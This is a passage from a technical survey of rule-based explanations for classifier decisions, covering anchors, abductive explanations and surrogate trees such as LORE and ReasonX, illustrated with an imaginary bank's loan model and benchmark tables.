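A rule's precision depends on the perturbation distribution as well as on the classifier. The figure of 87.5 percent for "late payment" comes from a distribution in which one late payer in eight has an otherwise clean file. If 30 percent of the bank's real late payers had otherwise clean files, the same formula would give the rule a precision of 70 percent among real applicants. If only 4 percent did, the precision would be 96 percent, and the rule would pass even the stricter threshold. *ReasonX* (2026), which introduces another rule-based tool, similarly notes that uniform sampling ignores correlations among features, so an estimate of fidelity can differ from fidelity on real data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, ask researchers who publish feature weights to report choices such as the perturbation distribution, and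 it makes sense to ask the same of researchers who publish anchors.

Even with good data, there are two ways to generate the variations that test a rule. In the earlier example, the broker's clients all have heavy debt and a low income. Ribeiro and colleagues hold the rule's conditions fixed and fill in the rest of the record from another person. This makes "came through the broker" a poor rule, because the bank refuses only 62.5 percent of the resulting variations. Seldon describes a sampler that draws training records in which the chosen features already have the right values. Every such record belongs to a real client of the broker, so the rule reaches 100 percent and can become the anchor. The first scheme is better for finding grounds, but it tests the classifier on people who may not exist. The second is better for foresight, but it can return a rule that names no ground.

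An anchor can also omit a word the classifier relies on because that word appears too often in the document. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, studied the original software for text, which varies a document by blanking out each word outside the rule with a probability of one half. They built a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" appears four times, the chance that all four copies are blanked out is 1 in 16, or 6.25 percent. "Good" alone then has a precision of 93.75 percent and fails the threshold, so the anchor needs both words. With a fifth "very", that chance drops to about 3 percent, "good" passes alone, and the explanation usually omits "very", even though the classifier still requires it.

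Something similar could happen to a loan applicant. Suppose the bank serves a poor district where 96 percent of applicants have a low income, and the other three facts remain evenly split. Among people with a late payment, the bank approves only those with no other mark, who are now 1 in 100. "If late payment, then refuse" is therefore an anchor with 99 percent precision. An applicant with just a late payment and a low income would receive this rule as her explanation. The rule leaves out her low income because nearly all applicants have one, even though she would have been approved with a higher income.

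Lopardo and colleagues also found that the software differs from the published method. By default, the code looks for the shortest rule rather than directly maximising coverage, and it blanks words out, whereas the paper describes replacing them with similar ones. In theory, an exhaustive search with exact precision never includes a word that the classifier ignores, but the sampling version sometimes does.

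The analysis by Lopardo and colleagues is reassuring about linear classifiers, for which an idealised search picks the words that contribute most to the outcome. They also compared the software's anchors with the words that theory predicts, measuring overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. For a logistic regression on film reviews, the average overlap was 0.32, rising to 0.59 for reviews on which the classifier was less than 75 percent confident. They attribute the difference to easy cases, where many rules are precise enough to pass and the software in effect chooses among them at random. A person refused by a wide margin could therefore receive one of many true rules, chosen for no good reason.

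Numerical features cause a further problem because the software has to cut them into ranges before it can form conditions. By default, Seldon cuts each one at its quartiles, the values that divide the data into four equal parts. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with an income below 20,000 euros and approves everyone else, and two of the quartile cuts fall at 15,000 and 28,000. An applicant who earns 18,000 is then in the same range as people the bank approves, and no available condition can separate her from them. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule matching the case exactly is always an anchor, so their search must eventually succeed. That guarantee fails once ranges replace exact values. Seldon acknowledges that the precision threshold may then be out of reach, in which case the software returns the rule with the widest coverage that it found. The applicant's letter would look the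 same whether or not the rule met the threshold, unless the bank reported the precision.

Numeric features also cause a problem for coverage. Mullins (2023), in *The Shape of Explanations*, treats anchors as rectangles in the space of possible cases and coverage as their size. If nobody knows how incomes are distributed and incomes have no upper limit, every rule of the form "income above some amount" is infinitely large, so coverage cannot rank them. Mullins recommends putting limits on every such feature, which makes the rules longer.

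### Exceptions and conflicts

Because an anchor may have exceptions, two anchors with opposite outcomes can apply to the same person. At a threshold of 0.85, the bank's anchor for our applicant is "if late payment, then refuse". The bank approves a second applicant whose only problem is a late payment. The anchor for that approval is "if no heavy debt, no new job and no low income, then approve", which has no exceptions. The second applicant meets the conditions of both anchors, but the first wrongly predicts a refusal.

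Ribeiro and colleagues think such conflicts are unlikely, and suggest that users investigate them and perhaps raise the threshold. At the bank, a threshold of 0.95 would remove the rule that causes the conflict. But an applicant who sees only one letter wouldn't know that a conflicting rule existed.

A more fundamental objection is that an outsider may learn little about a classifier from a rule with exceptions. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the classifiers that could be in use, which they measure by how well the remaining ones could fit random labels. They proved that an anchor with precision below 1 is not informative if the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth. The exceptions in such a tree can be so small and numerous that the tree could give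 any outcomes to a finite list of people covered by the rule and still have the stated precision overall.

The result describes a worst case, and a real credit model is unlikely to be so extreme. Günther and colleagues showed that the same anchor becomes informative if the tree's depth is limited, so a lender could make its anchors more useful by disclosing how complex its model is. They also showed that an anchor with precision of exactly 1 and some coverage is informative for trees of any depth. Sampling alone can never establish that a rule has no exceptions, so other researchers have audited anchors with exact methods.

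### A benchmark from 2026

Xing and Lagniez (2026), in *MiSS*, compared anchors with newer and older alternatives on ten datasets of ordinary records. Their own method, MiSS, also looks for a small set of facts that keeps the outcome the same with a chosen probability. It uses a logic solver to propose sets and sampling to test them. Another competitor, CORELS, builds an ordered list of rules. These are the results for three of the methods:

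| Dataset (features) | Anchor precision | MiSS precision | CORELS precision | Anchor coverage | CORELS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (16) | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Breast (30) | 85.9% | 79.8% | 91.4% | 51.1% | 39.0% |
| Credit (23) | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 48.5% | 48.3% |
| Heart (13) | 86.1% | 89.0% | 93.7% | 49.5% | 43.5% |
| Mushroom (22) | 84.3% | 81.2% | 92.7% | 50.9% | 39.4% |
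| Optdigits (64) | 74.6% | 81.5% | 79.3% | 46.5% | 27.6% |
| Splice (60) | 85.1% | 86.6% | 89.8% | 49.4% | 39.7% |
| Vowel (12) | 68.4% | 77.3% | 75.6% | 42.9% | 31.1% |
| Wine (13) | 90.1% | 91.9% | 98.8% | 47.1% | 48.6% |
| Quality (11) | 84.5% | 86.5% | 94.6% | 50.4% | 45.0% |

MiSS was more precise than anchors on seven of the ten datasets, and CORELS was more precise than anchors on all ten, though usually with lower coverage. Anchors reached 95 percent precision only on the bank and credit data. These results are much weaker than those from 2018, but the two sets of figures are hard to compare. Xing and Lagniez measure coverage by drawing random sets of features to hold fixed and counting how many include all the features in the explanation, rather than by the share of people a rule applies to. If each feature has an even chance of being in a set, as in their main experiments on three-dimensional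 shapes, an explanation with one feature scores about 50 percent and one with two scores about 25 percent. Coverage near 50 percent therefore suggests that most of these anchors contained only one feature, which may be why their precision was low.

The results also call for caution because the classifier was always a logistic regression, which a person can often read without an anchor. Two further competitors, LORE and SkopeRules, use different methods but have identical precision and coverage on eight of the ten datasets, so the benchmark may not have captured how they differ.

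MiSS is guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient set only if adding a fact to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. This assumption fails for the imaginary bank, where "late payment" is sufficient at a threshold of 0.85 but "late payment and no heavy debt" is not. MiSS would still find the right answer here because it tests single facts first, but with larger sets it could discard a good explanation after rejecting a longer one.

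### The cost in queries

Anchors took between 0.03 and 0.16 seconds per case on nine of those datasets, and 2.2 seconds on the tenth. The time depends mostly on how quickly the classifier makes predictions. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the original algorithm took an average of 0.18 seconds per case for boosted trees that predicted income, 8.5 seconds for a random forest on the same task, and 513 seconds for Llama 3 8B, a language model used to identify positive film reviews.

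Their remedy is to store broad, imprecise rules from previous searches and reuse them. For a new case, the program retrieves the rule from the most similar earlier case, swaps in the closest matching features, and adds conditions until the rule meets the threshold. This cut the average time for Llama to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87 percent. The rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions on average, and their coverage fell from 10 to 9 percent. One drawback is that the rule a refused applicant receives could depend on who applied before her.

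Confirming one flawless rule at the imaginary bank took at least 59 queries, not counting those used to find it, and a full search can take thousands. A bank with a fast scoring model can easily run that many. An applicant or auditor with only a limited number of queries could check a few variations of the applicant's file, but would probably have to rely on the bank to compute the anchor.

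## Rules that hold without exception: abductive explanations

At a threshold of 0.85, the imaginary bank's anchor "if late payment, then refuse" also fits an applicant whom the bank approves. An abductive explanation has no such exceptions, because it is a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the outcome whatever the rest of her file contains. The set is also minimal, meaning that if any fact were left out, some possible applicant with the remaining facts would get a different outcome.

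Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces the approach to two teams that worked independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, took the name "prime-implicant explanation" from logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, named theirs after abduction, reasoning back from an observation to premises that would explain it. Other researchers call the same thing a "sufficient reason".

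### Facts that settle the outcome and facts that could change it

As before, let f be the classifier and x the case. A set S of features is sufficient if every possible case z that matches x on those features gets the same outcome:

for all z: (zᵢ = xᵢ for every i in S) → f(z) = f(x).

S is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and removing any one feature would make it insufficient. Unlike the definition of an anchor, this one uses no threshold or perturbation distribution, so the mix of applicants doesn't matter. In the poor district described earlier, an applicant with only a late payment and a low income could get the anchor "if late payment, then refuse", because nearly everyone there has a low income. Her only abductive explanation includes both facts, as it would in a rich district.

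Our usual applicant has a late payment, a new job, a low income and no heavy debt. Her refusal has exactly two abductive explanations, {late payment, new job} and {late payment, low income}. Either pair scores 3, which is enough for a refusal, and nothing else in a file can lower the score. A late payment alone scores only 2, and so do a new job and a low income together.

The counterpart is the contrastive explanation, a set of facts whose change can alter the outcome while everything else stays as it is:

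there is a z with (zᵢ = xᵢ for every i not in S) and f(z) ≠ f(x).

Again, the set must contain nothing superfluous. The applicant also has two contrastive sets, {late payment} and {new job, low income}. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, describes abductive explanations as answers to "why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "why not?". A contrastive set lists what would have had to be different, which the applicant may or may not be able to change.

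An explanation can have no spare facts and still not be the shortest. Shih and colleagues give the example of a university that considers four things: work experience, whether this is a first application, the entrance exam and school grades. A student with all four in her favour gets in. Work experience and good grades are enough to guarantee admission, but the paper's table of outcomes yields two other abductive explanations with three facts each, one without work experience and one without grades. Researchers therefore distinguish between subset-minimal explanations, which no longer guarantee the decision if any fact is dropped, and smallest explanations, which have the fewest facts of all. The choice between them considerably affects computing time.

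### Finding an explanation by deletion

The standard method begins with everything known about the case and throws out what it can:

1. Write the classifier as a set of logical or arithmetical constraints.
2. Hold all the applicant's facts fixed.
3. Release one fact, and ask a solver whether any profile that fits the facts still held would get a different outcome.
4. If there is no such profile, leave the fact out for good. If there is one, put the fact back.
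5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each remaining fact.

A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. For the bank, the constraints are the formula and the demand that the score be below 3. If the program tests the facts in the order shown here, it takes four calls to the solver:

| Fact released | Facts still held | Lowest possible score | Result |
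|---|---|---|---|
| No heavy debt | Late payment, new job, low income | 4 | Leave out |
| New job | Late payment, low income | 3 | Leave out |
| Low income | Late payment | 2 | Put back |
| Late payment | Low income | 1 | Put back |

The result is {late payment, low income}. If the program had tested the low income before the new job, it would have returned {late payment, new job}.

One pass is enough because holding more facts fixed can never break a guarantee. As Marques-Silva points out, the program therefore only has to check the removal of single facts, not of every combination. Anchors lack this property, since an extra condition can lower a rule's precision. Suppose someone ran the deletion method with a precision threshold of 0.85 instead of a guarantee, and tried removing the new job first, then the low income, the absence of heavy debt and the late payment. The low income would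 have to stay, because "late payment and no heavy debt" is below the threshold. The program would end with {late payment, low income}, even though the late payment alone meets the threshold.

Step 1 takes the most work for real classifiers. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) shows how it works for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. One example tree outputs −1 for people aged 30 or over who earn at least 50,000, +1 for people in that age group who earn less, +3 for people aged 25 to 29, and −2 for younger people. Each path through the tree becomes an if-then constraint, another constraint adds up the trees' outputs, and the sign of the total decides the class. If this were the only tree, being 27 would be a complete explanation, but the explanation for a 40-year-old who earned 40,000 would need both age and income.

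In their 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues encoded neural networks in which each unit outputs the larger of a weighted sum and zero. They gave every unit a yes-or-no variable that records which of the two it outputs. Shih and colleagues instead converted the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that always gives the same answers as the classifier and makes later questions quick to answer. The conversion takes the most computation. For the simplest Bayesian classifiers with n yes-or-no features, their bound on the diagram's size grows like 2 to the power n/2.

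### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

A hitting set for a family of sets contains at least one member of each. The bank's contrastive sets are {late payment} and {new job, low income}. A set that hits both must contain the late payment and one of the other two facts, so the minimal hitting sets are {late payment, new job} and {late payment, low income}, which are the two abductive explanations. The contrastive sets are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations, since the late payment alone hits both, and so do the new job and the low income together.

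Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this always holds, building on Reiter's work on diagnosis from the 1980s. One direction is simple to show. If a set of facts shared no fact with some contrastive set, every fact in that contrastive set would be free to change, and the outcome could change with it, so the first set would not be sufficient.

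The result helps find the smallest explanation, a task for which Ignatiev and colleagues had already used hitting sets in 2018. The program tries a set of facts, and each failed set produces a counterexample that the next one must take into account. At the bank, the empty set fails because a person with no marks gets a loan. That person differs from our applicant in three facts, so any explanation must include at least one of them. Suppose the program tries the new job, then the late payment, then the low income. Each fails because the bank approves people with only one mark, and each failure shows that the explanation must include at least one of the other two facts. No single fact meets all these requirements, so the program moves on to pairs. When it tries the late payment with the low income, the solver finds no counterexample.

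The duality also implies that a fact that forms a contrastive set by itself must appear in every abductive explanation, as the late payment does here. The absence of heavy debt appears in none. Someone who saw all the explanations could summarize the grounds as "a late payment, and either a new job or a low income", but someone who received only the one with the new job could not tell that a low income could replace it.

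The order of deletion determines which explanation she gets, and somebody has to choose that order. Ignatiev and colleagues noticed this in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. When their program tested pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it removed the top of the picture and kept the bottom. They acknowledged that such an explanation is logically correct but may give no reasonable hint of why the network classified the image as a 3. Starting with pixels far from the centre gave a different explanation, and starting with dark pixels gave another.

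A bank that preferred not to mention low incomes could exploit this by always testing that fact first. Its letters would still be true, but they would leave that fact out whenever another exact rule was available. Publishing a fixed order would make this harder to do unnoticed, and sending all the explanations would prevent it, at least where the list is short.

### An audit of anchors

Once a classifier is in logical form, a single call to the solver can tell whether a given rule has exceptions. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used this to check anchors. They trained boosted trees on five datasets, three of which Ribeiro and colleagues had used to introduce anchors. COMPAS records and German credit data made up the rest. They computed an anchor for every distinct case and asked the solver for a counterexample:

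| Data (features) | Anchors with exceptions | Average length of anchor | Average length of abductive explanation | Average length of smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (12) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending (9) | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest (15) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS (11) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German credit (21) | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

In two of the five datasets, more than 99 percent of anchors had at least one exception, and in two more, over 80 percent did. In the fifth, the lending data, nearly all anchors were exact even though most must have had just one condition, perhaps because a single feature, such as the credit score, often determines the outcome.

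LIME's explanations failed the same check less often than anchors did on four of the datasets, but the comparison makes LIME look better than it is. The researchers had to set the number of features in each LIME explanation, and they used the length of an abductive explanation. The anchors were shorter, and a shorter rule is more likely to have exceptions.

The paper also gives an example small enough to check by hand, a toy classifier that sorts animals into seven classes with one tiny tree for each class. The anchor for the pit viper is "if no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, then reptile". This rule also covers the toad, which the classifier labels an amphibian. An exact rule for the viper takes six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Replacing "a tail" with "venomous" gives another exact rule for this classifier.

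Defenders of anchors can fairly reply that an anchor is meant to have high precision only under its perturbation distribution, while the solver searches every combination of values, however strange. The 2019 paper itself calls it unsurprising that most local explanations fail this test. The audit also recorded only whether an anchor had exceptions, not how many. One exception among thousands of profiles was enough for an anchor to fail, so the results are compatible with the high average precisions that Ribeiro and colleagues measured on real records.

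The toad is harder to dismiss because it was in the dataset. More generally, someone who receives a rule in a letter doesn't see the distribution behind it and will probably read "if" as "whenever". Read that way, most of the audited anchors were false.

### Excluding applicants who cannot exist

The solver can be set to ignore impossible combinations of feature values. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, do this by treating the classifier as undefined on those combinations, so a rule no longer has to hold for them. They proved that every explanation found without this restriction contains one that is valid under it and is the same length or shorter.

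In one example, an invented company decides which graduates to interview based on whether they took four courses: logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. The classifier shortlists a student who took only the last two. If the university's enrolment rules are ignored, the explanation is that she took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. But the university requires probability before artificial intelligence, so the explanation can be shortened to say that she took artificial intelligence but not logic. For students who took knowledge representation, that course alone is a complete explanation, because the classifier shortlists every combination of courses that includes it and that the rules allow.

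A drawback of constraints is that they can produce explanations citing facts the classifier doesn't use. If the solver is given the constraint that all the bank's broker's clients have heavy debt and a low income, "came through the broker" becomes an abductive explanation, although the formula has no term for brokers. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such explanations superfluous and show that they can be very numerous. In one of their examples, a single feature decides the outcome, but that feature is present exactly when at least half of the others are. With 21 features in all, a case that has every feature gets 184,756 explanations of ten facts each, in addition to the one that cites the deciding feature.

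Cooper and Amgoud propose to discard any explanation if another one covers all the same possible cases and more. This removes the explanation that mentions the broker, because "heavy debt and low income" applies to all of his clients and presumably to other people too. It also makes explanations considerably harder to compute, so they offer a version that needs less computation because it uses only a sample of cases, but it loses some of the guarantees.

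Someone also has to decide which cases are impossible. A course prerequisite is a safe constraint if the university enforces it, but "nobody with a new job has a high income" is only a pattern in the data. An applicant who breaks that pattern could meet every condition of an "exact" rule and still get a different outcome.

### Long rules and hard computations

Exactness makes rules longer. In the 2018 experiments on small neural networks, the average share of features kept in an abductive explanation ranged from 28.5 to 86.7 percent across datasets, with a mean of 60.5 percent. On one dataset with 14 features, explanations used anywhere from one feature to all 14. For the digits, the average explanation kept 64 percent of the 784 pixels. A refusal letter that listed nine of the 21 facts in a German credit file would be exact, but few applicants would probably read it all.

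Chagas and colleagues point out that an abductive explanation guarantees the class but not the classifier's confidence. The bank gave our applicant a score of 4, but "late payment and new job" guarantees only a 3, the lowest score that leads to refusal. To guarantee a 4, the rule would have to include her low income. In Chagas and colleagues' tests on boosted trees, explanations that also guaranteed a chosen level of confidence were only modestly longer.

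Cooper and Amgoud cite a proof that checking whether a set of facts is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every classifier. The difficulty depends largely on the type of model and on how short the explanation has to be. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) review the results so far in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. For a single decision tree, a subset-minimal explanation is easy to compute, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. For neural networks, finding the smallest one is harder still, since no fast method is known even for a program that could solve any NP problem instantly.

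Marques-Silva objects in his 2022 overview that people read too much into such results. Solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and he reports that exact explanations of random forests took less time to compute than heuristic ones. The audit of anchors partly supports him. Turning a faulty anchor into an exact rule took less than half a second on average for four of the datasets, but 8 seconds for the German credit data, where finding the smallest exact rule took 63 seconds. In 2018, however, the program could not find the smallest explanation for even one digit within an hour. A bank that needs only subset-minimal rules for boosted trees could probably compute them now.

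### Allowing exceptions again

Because exact rules are long, several researchers again allow a few exceptions while trying to keep some kind of proof. Bassan and colleagues include Blanc, Lange and Tan's 2021 work in this group. The usual condition is the same as for an anchor, but these researchers aim to compute the probability properly and leave no superfluous facts in the rule.

Weakening the demand can make an explanation harder to find. As Bassan and colleagues recount, Arenas and colleagues showed in 2022 that even a subset-minimal explanation of this kind is NP-hard to find for a decision tree, where the exact version is easy to find. As in the earlier bank example, adding a fact can lower the probability, so deleting facts one at a time no longer reliably leads to a minimal rule.

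Bassan and colleagues showed that the difficulty largely disappears for global explanations, which concern the classifier's behaviour across all cases. Two profiles drawn at random from the bank's 16 get the same decision 53 percent of the time. The figure rises to 66 percent if both must have the same entry for late payments, 81 percent if they must also match on heavy debt, and 87.5 percent if they match on the new job as well. Requiring a match on another feature never lowers this average, so deletion works again. When the distribution is a fixed set of recorded cases, they proved that a subset-minimal global explanation can be found in polynomial time, even for neural networks. The same task for a single decision remains NP-hard.

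That helps a regulator who wants to know which features a bank's model mainly relies on. It is less useful to an applicant who was refused, because a set of features that usually determines the outcome may not have determined hers.

### Larger networks and other kinds of data

Another way to save time is to guarantee the outcome only for small changes to the features outside the explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, March 2026) does this for image classifiers, and also releases many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately isn't enough to justify releasing a group, because pixels that pass alone may still change the outcome together. In the bank example, our applicant would still be refused without the new job or without the low income, but not without both. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a group of pixels, and releases the group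 only if that limit is too low to change the outcome.

On one network for the GTSRB image collection, FAME's explanations averaged 322 features and took 7.4 seconds, while those from VERIX+, the best earlier method, averaged 338 features and took 185 seconds. FAME was faster on all four networks in the main comparison, and its explanations were shorter on three and slightly longer on the fourth. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a deeper network, a ResNet, and believe they are the first to do so with formal guarantees.

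The guarantee covers only small changes to the input. For the GTSRB images, no pixel value could change by more than 0.01. This limit makes sense for images, where the concern is that invisible noise might change the answer. A loan rule with a similar limit would cover only applicants whose other details were almost the same as hers, so it would not help a brother with a very different income.

Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that a sufficient explanation always exists when every record has the same fields, as loan files do, if only because the complete record is one. For text and molecules, one may not exist. Suppose a favourable review consists only of the word "great". Quoting that word is not a sufficient explanation, because "not great" also contains it and is unfavourable, and the review has nothing more to quote. In nine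 of the ten collections of texts, proteins and molecules that Weinbauer and colleagues examined, at least one item was contained in another with a different label, so no classifier that reproduces those labels can have a sufficient explanation for every item. An employer whose software reads free-text applications could have the same problem, and more computing time would not solve it.

### Who can compute an exact rule

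The deletion method needs the classifier written out as constraints. An outsider who can only submit invented profiles could still work out the imaginary bank's rules, since there are just 16 profiles to try. With 30 yes-or-no features, there would be more than a billion. According to *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, a paper from March 2026, methods that only query a classifier can handle larger models, but their explanations are approximate and carry no hard guarantees.

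So the applicant usually depends on the bank for an exact rule, as she does for an anchor. The difference is that a court or supervisory authority that obtained the model could verify an exact rule with one call to a solver, and if the rule were false, the solver would return a counterexample that anyone could check. Without access to the model, an outsider can train a simpler one to imitate it and compute exact rules for the imitation, but Boumazouza and colleagues warn that the guarantee for those rules does not necessarily hold for the original.

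## Rules taken from a simpler model that imitates the black box

A surrogate is a readable model trained to imitate a black box, either near one case (a local surrogate) or everywhere (a global surrogate). Most surrogates that yield rules are decision trees, because each path from the top of a tree to an outcome is an if-then rule. The rule describes the tree exactly, but how accurately it describes the black box depends on how well the tree imitates it.

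### Breeding neighbours for one applicant

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced a local method called LORE. They assume that whoever explains the decision can query the black box as often as necessary, which they consider realistic in a court case or when a company tests its own software. LORE has four steps:

1. Create about a thousand artificial neighbours of the case, aiming for half with the same outcome and half with the other one.
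2. Train a decision tree on these neighbours and the outcomes that the black box gives them.
3. Report the path that the case follows through the tree as the rule.
4. Report the nearest paths to the other outcome as counterfactual rules.

Purely random variations might nearly all get the same outcome, and a tree would learn little from them. LORE therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over several generations. The algorithm starts with copies of the case. In each generation it selects the fittest candidates, swaps some values between pairs of them, and replaces other values with random ones drawn from the data. When the program is looking for neighbours with the same outcome as the case x, the fitness of a candidate z is

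fitness(z) = same(z) + (1 − d(x, z)) − copy(z).

The term same(z) is 1 if the black box gives z the same outcome as x, and 0 otherwise. The distance d runs from 0 to 1, and the middle term is larger when z is closer to x. The last term is 1 if z is identical to x, which stops the population from filling with copies of x. To find neighbours with the other outcome, the program runs again with the first term reversed.

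The imaginary bank's applicant has a late payment, a new job and a low income, and d is the share of the four facts that differ between her profile and another. The same profile without the new job is also refused, so its fitness is 1 + 0.75 − 0 = 1.75. An exact copy gets only 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The profile without the late payment is approved, so it gets 0.75 in the first run but 1.75 in the second. The refused half of the population would therefore concentrate on the three refused profiles that are one change away from hers, and the approved half on the only approved profile that is one change away.

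A tree trained on those neighbours needs a single question: "late payment, refuse; otherwise approve". It gives the right outcome for the applicant and for all four profiles one change away. Further out, it does worse:

| Changes from the applicant's profile | Profiles | Tree matches the bank |
|---|---|---|
| At most one | 5 | 5 |
| At most two | 11 | 9 |
| At most three | 15 | 11 |
| Any number | 16 | 12 |

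LORE would give the applicant the rule "if late payment, then refuse" and add that she would have been approved without the late payment. Both statements are true in her case. But the rule is false for someone whose only problem is a late payment, and a perfect score in the neighbourhood doesn't show how far the neighbourhood extends. The tree also omits her other route to approval, a settled job and a higher income, because that route takes two changes.

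### Reading counterfactuals off the tree

A later article on LORE by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, works through the refusal of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car. His path through the tree gives the rule "if aged 25 or under, a clerk, and income 900 or less, then deny". Four other paths end in approval, and the program counts how many conditions he fails on each:

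| Path to approval | Conditions he fails |
|---|---|
| 25 or under, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| Over 17 and up to 25, employer | 1 |
| Over 25, income 1,500 or less, owns a car | 2 |
| Over 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE keeps the two paths with the lowest count, in which he either earns a little over 900 or becomes an employer. Their counts are equal, so they rank as equally easy, though one might take a small pay rise and the other a new career. The 2018 paper acknowledges that the same method could produce advice to be younger, and suggests adding knowledge about each feature to rule out such advice.

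The advice may also change the tree's decision without changing the black box's. In the 2018 tests, the researchers altered cases as the counterfactual rules described and gave them to the black box, which changed its decision 59 percent of the time on average. In the later article, LORE's figures were 78 percent for German credit data and 87 percent for COMPAS records, compared with 31 and 80 percent for a method modelled on Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals and run inside the same genetic algorithm.

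### How well the local trees imitate

A surrogate can even get the applicant's own case wrong, in which case her path through the tree ends in an outcome she did not receive. Guidotti and colleagues measured how often the tree and the black box agreed on the case itself, and compared the local trees with a single tree trained on all the test cases:

| Data | Agreement, local tree | Agreement, single tree | Depth, local tree | Depth, single tree |
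|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 91.2% | 90.1% | 4.2 | 12 |
| COMPAS | 94.2% | 90.2% | 4.7 | 12 |
| German credit | 92.5% | 88.0% | 5.0 | 6 |

The local trees agreed with the black box slightly more often and were much smaller, but they still disagreed with it for 6 to 9 percent of people. An anchor cannot disagree in this way, because its search starts from the outcome the black box gave. The paper also reports agreement scores of 0.96 to 0.99 on the artificial neighbours, but the trees were trained on those cases, so the scores overstate the agreement.

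The genetic algorithm relies on chance, so a second run can produce a different tree. Across ten runs on the same cases, LORE's rules shared more features with one another than anchors did, for all nine combinations of data and classifier. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 for LORE and from 0.32 to 0.79 for anchors. Guidotti and colleagues also found that LORE's rules covered more cases than anchors but were less precise.

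An overlap of 0.69 still means that two applicants with identical files could get noticeably different letters. Guidotti and colleagues later built a version of LORE to reduce this problem. It generates several neighbourhoods instead of one, trains a tree on each, merges the trees into one, and extracts the rules from that. A quirk of one randomly generated neighbourhood then has less influence on the result. The later version also lets the user exclude counterfactuals that nobody could act on, such as becoming younger. But merging cannot correct an error that all the neighbourhoods share. At the bank, every neighbourhood would be concentrated around the same few profiles, so the merged tree would consistently test only for the late payment.

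### Putting questions to a surrogate

LORE produces a fixed set of rules for each case, while the tool in *ReasonX* lets users query an existing decision tree under their own conditions. The tree may be the real classifier or a surrogate. The program turns every path through the tree into a set of linear inequalities. The user describes the applicant, names the desired outcome, and adds constraints such as "age cannot fall" or "place of birth stays the same". A solver then returns every region of the tree that meets all the conditions, or the point in each region nearest to the applicant.

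For example, suppose a tree refuses anyone whose two scores add up to less than 5, and an applicant has 2 in each. If she can't change the first score, the second must be at least 3 for approval. The condition is the same if she leaves the second score unspecified, so a person could learn it before completing an application. LORE doesn't allow this because it needs a complete case.

Our applicant cannot undo the late payment, so suppose she asks LORE what else would get her approved. LORE finds no answer in the one-question tree it would grow for her, because every path to approval in that tree requires a clean payment record. Yet the bank would approve her despite the late payment if she had a settled job and a higher income.

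*ReasonX* includes a check on surrogates, but it would not catch this mistake. For each counterfactual rule, the program can sample 10,000 points that satisfy the rule, run the black box on them, and report how many get the outcome the rule predicts. This can expose bad advice but not missing advice, since there is no rule to test.

Queries can also cover two models at once. In one demonstration, the researchers imitated a company retraining its model by training one tree on each half of a set of income records. For the same 61-year-old man, the first tree predicted the higher income class once his capital gains passed 5,095.50 dollars, and the second once they passed 5,119. Gains just above the first threshold would therefore not have been enough for the second tree. A user who asks for conditions that satisfy both trees gets advice that still holds after this update, though not necessarily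 after the next one.

The researchers compared the tool with anchors on 100 people from the income data. The black box was a set of boosted trees, and the surrogate was a single global tree that agreed with it on 92 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the tree's depth. The user can set a minimum confidence, below which the tool returns no rule:

| Method | People who got a rule | Precision | Coverage | Conditions per rule | Seconds |
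|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, threshold 0.80 | 100% | 88.7% | 23.4% | 1.6 | 0.293 |
| Anchors, threshold 0.95 | 100% | 93.0% | 17.4% | 2.7 | 0.303 |
| ReasonX, depth 3, minimum 0.80 | 81% | 96.4% | 60.7% | 3.0 | 0.015 |
| ReasonX, depth 3, minimum 0.95 | 70% | 97.9% | 69.4% | 3.0 | 0.009 |
| ReasonX, depth 5, minimum 0.95 | 76% | 98.8% | 60.2% | 4.0 | 0.010 |

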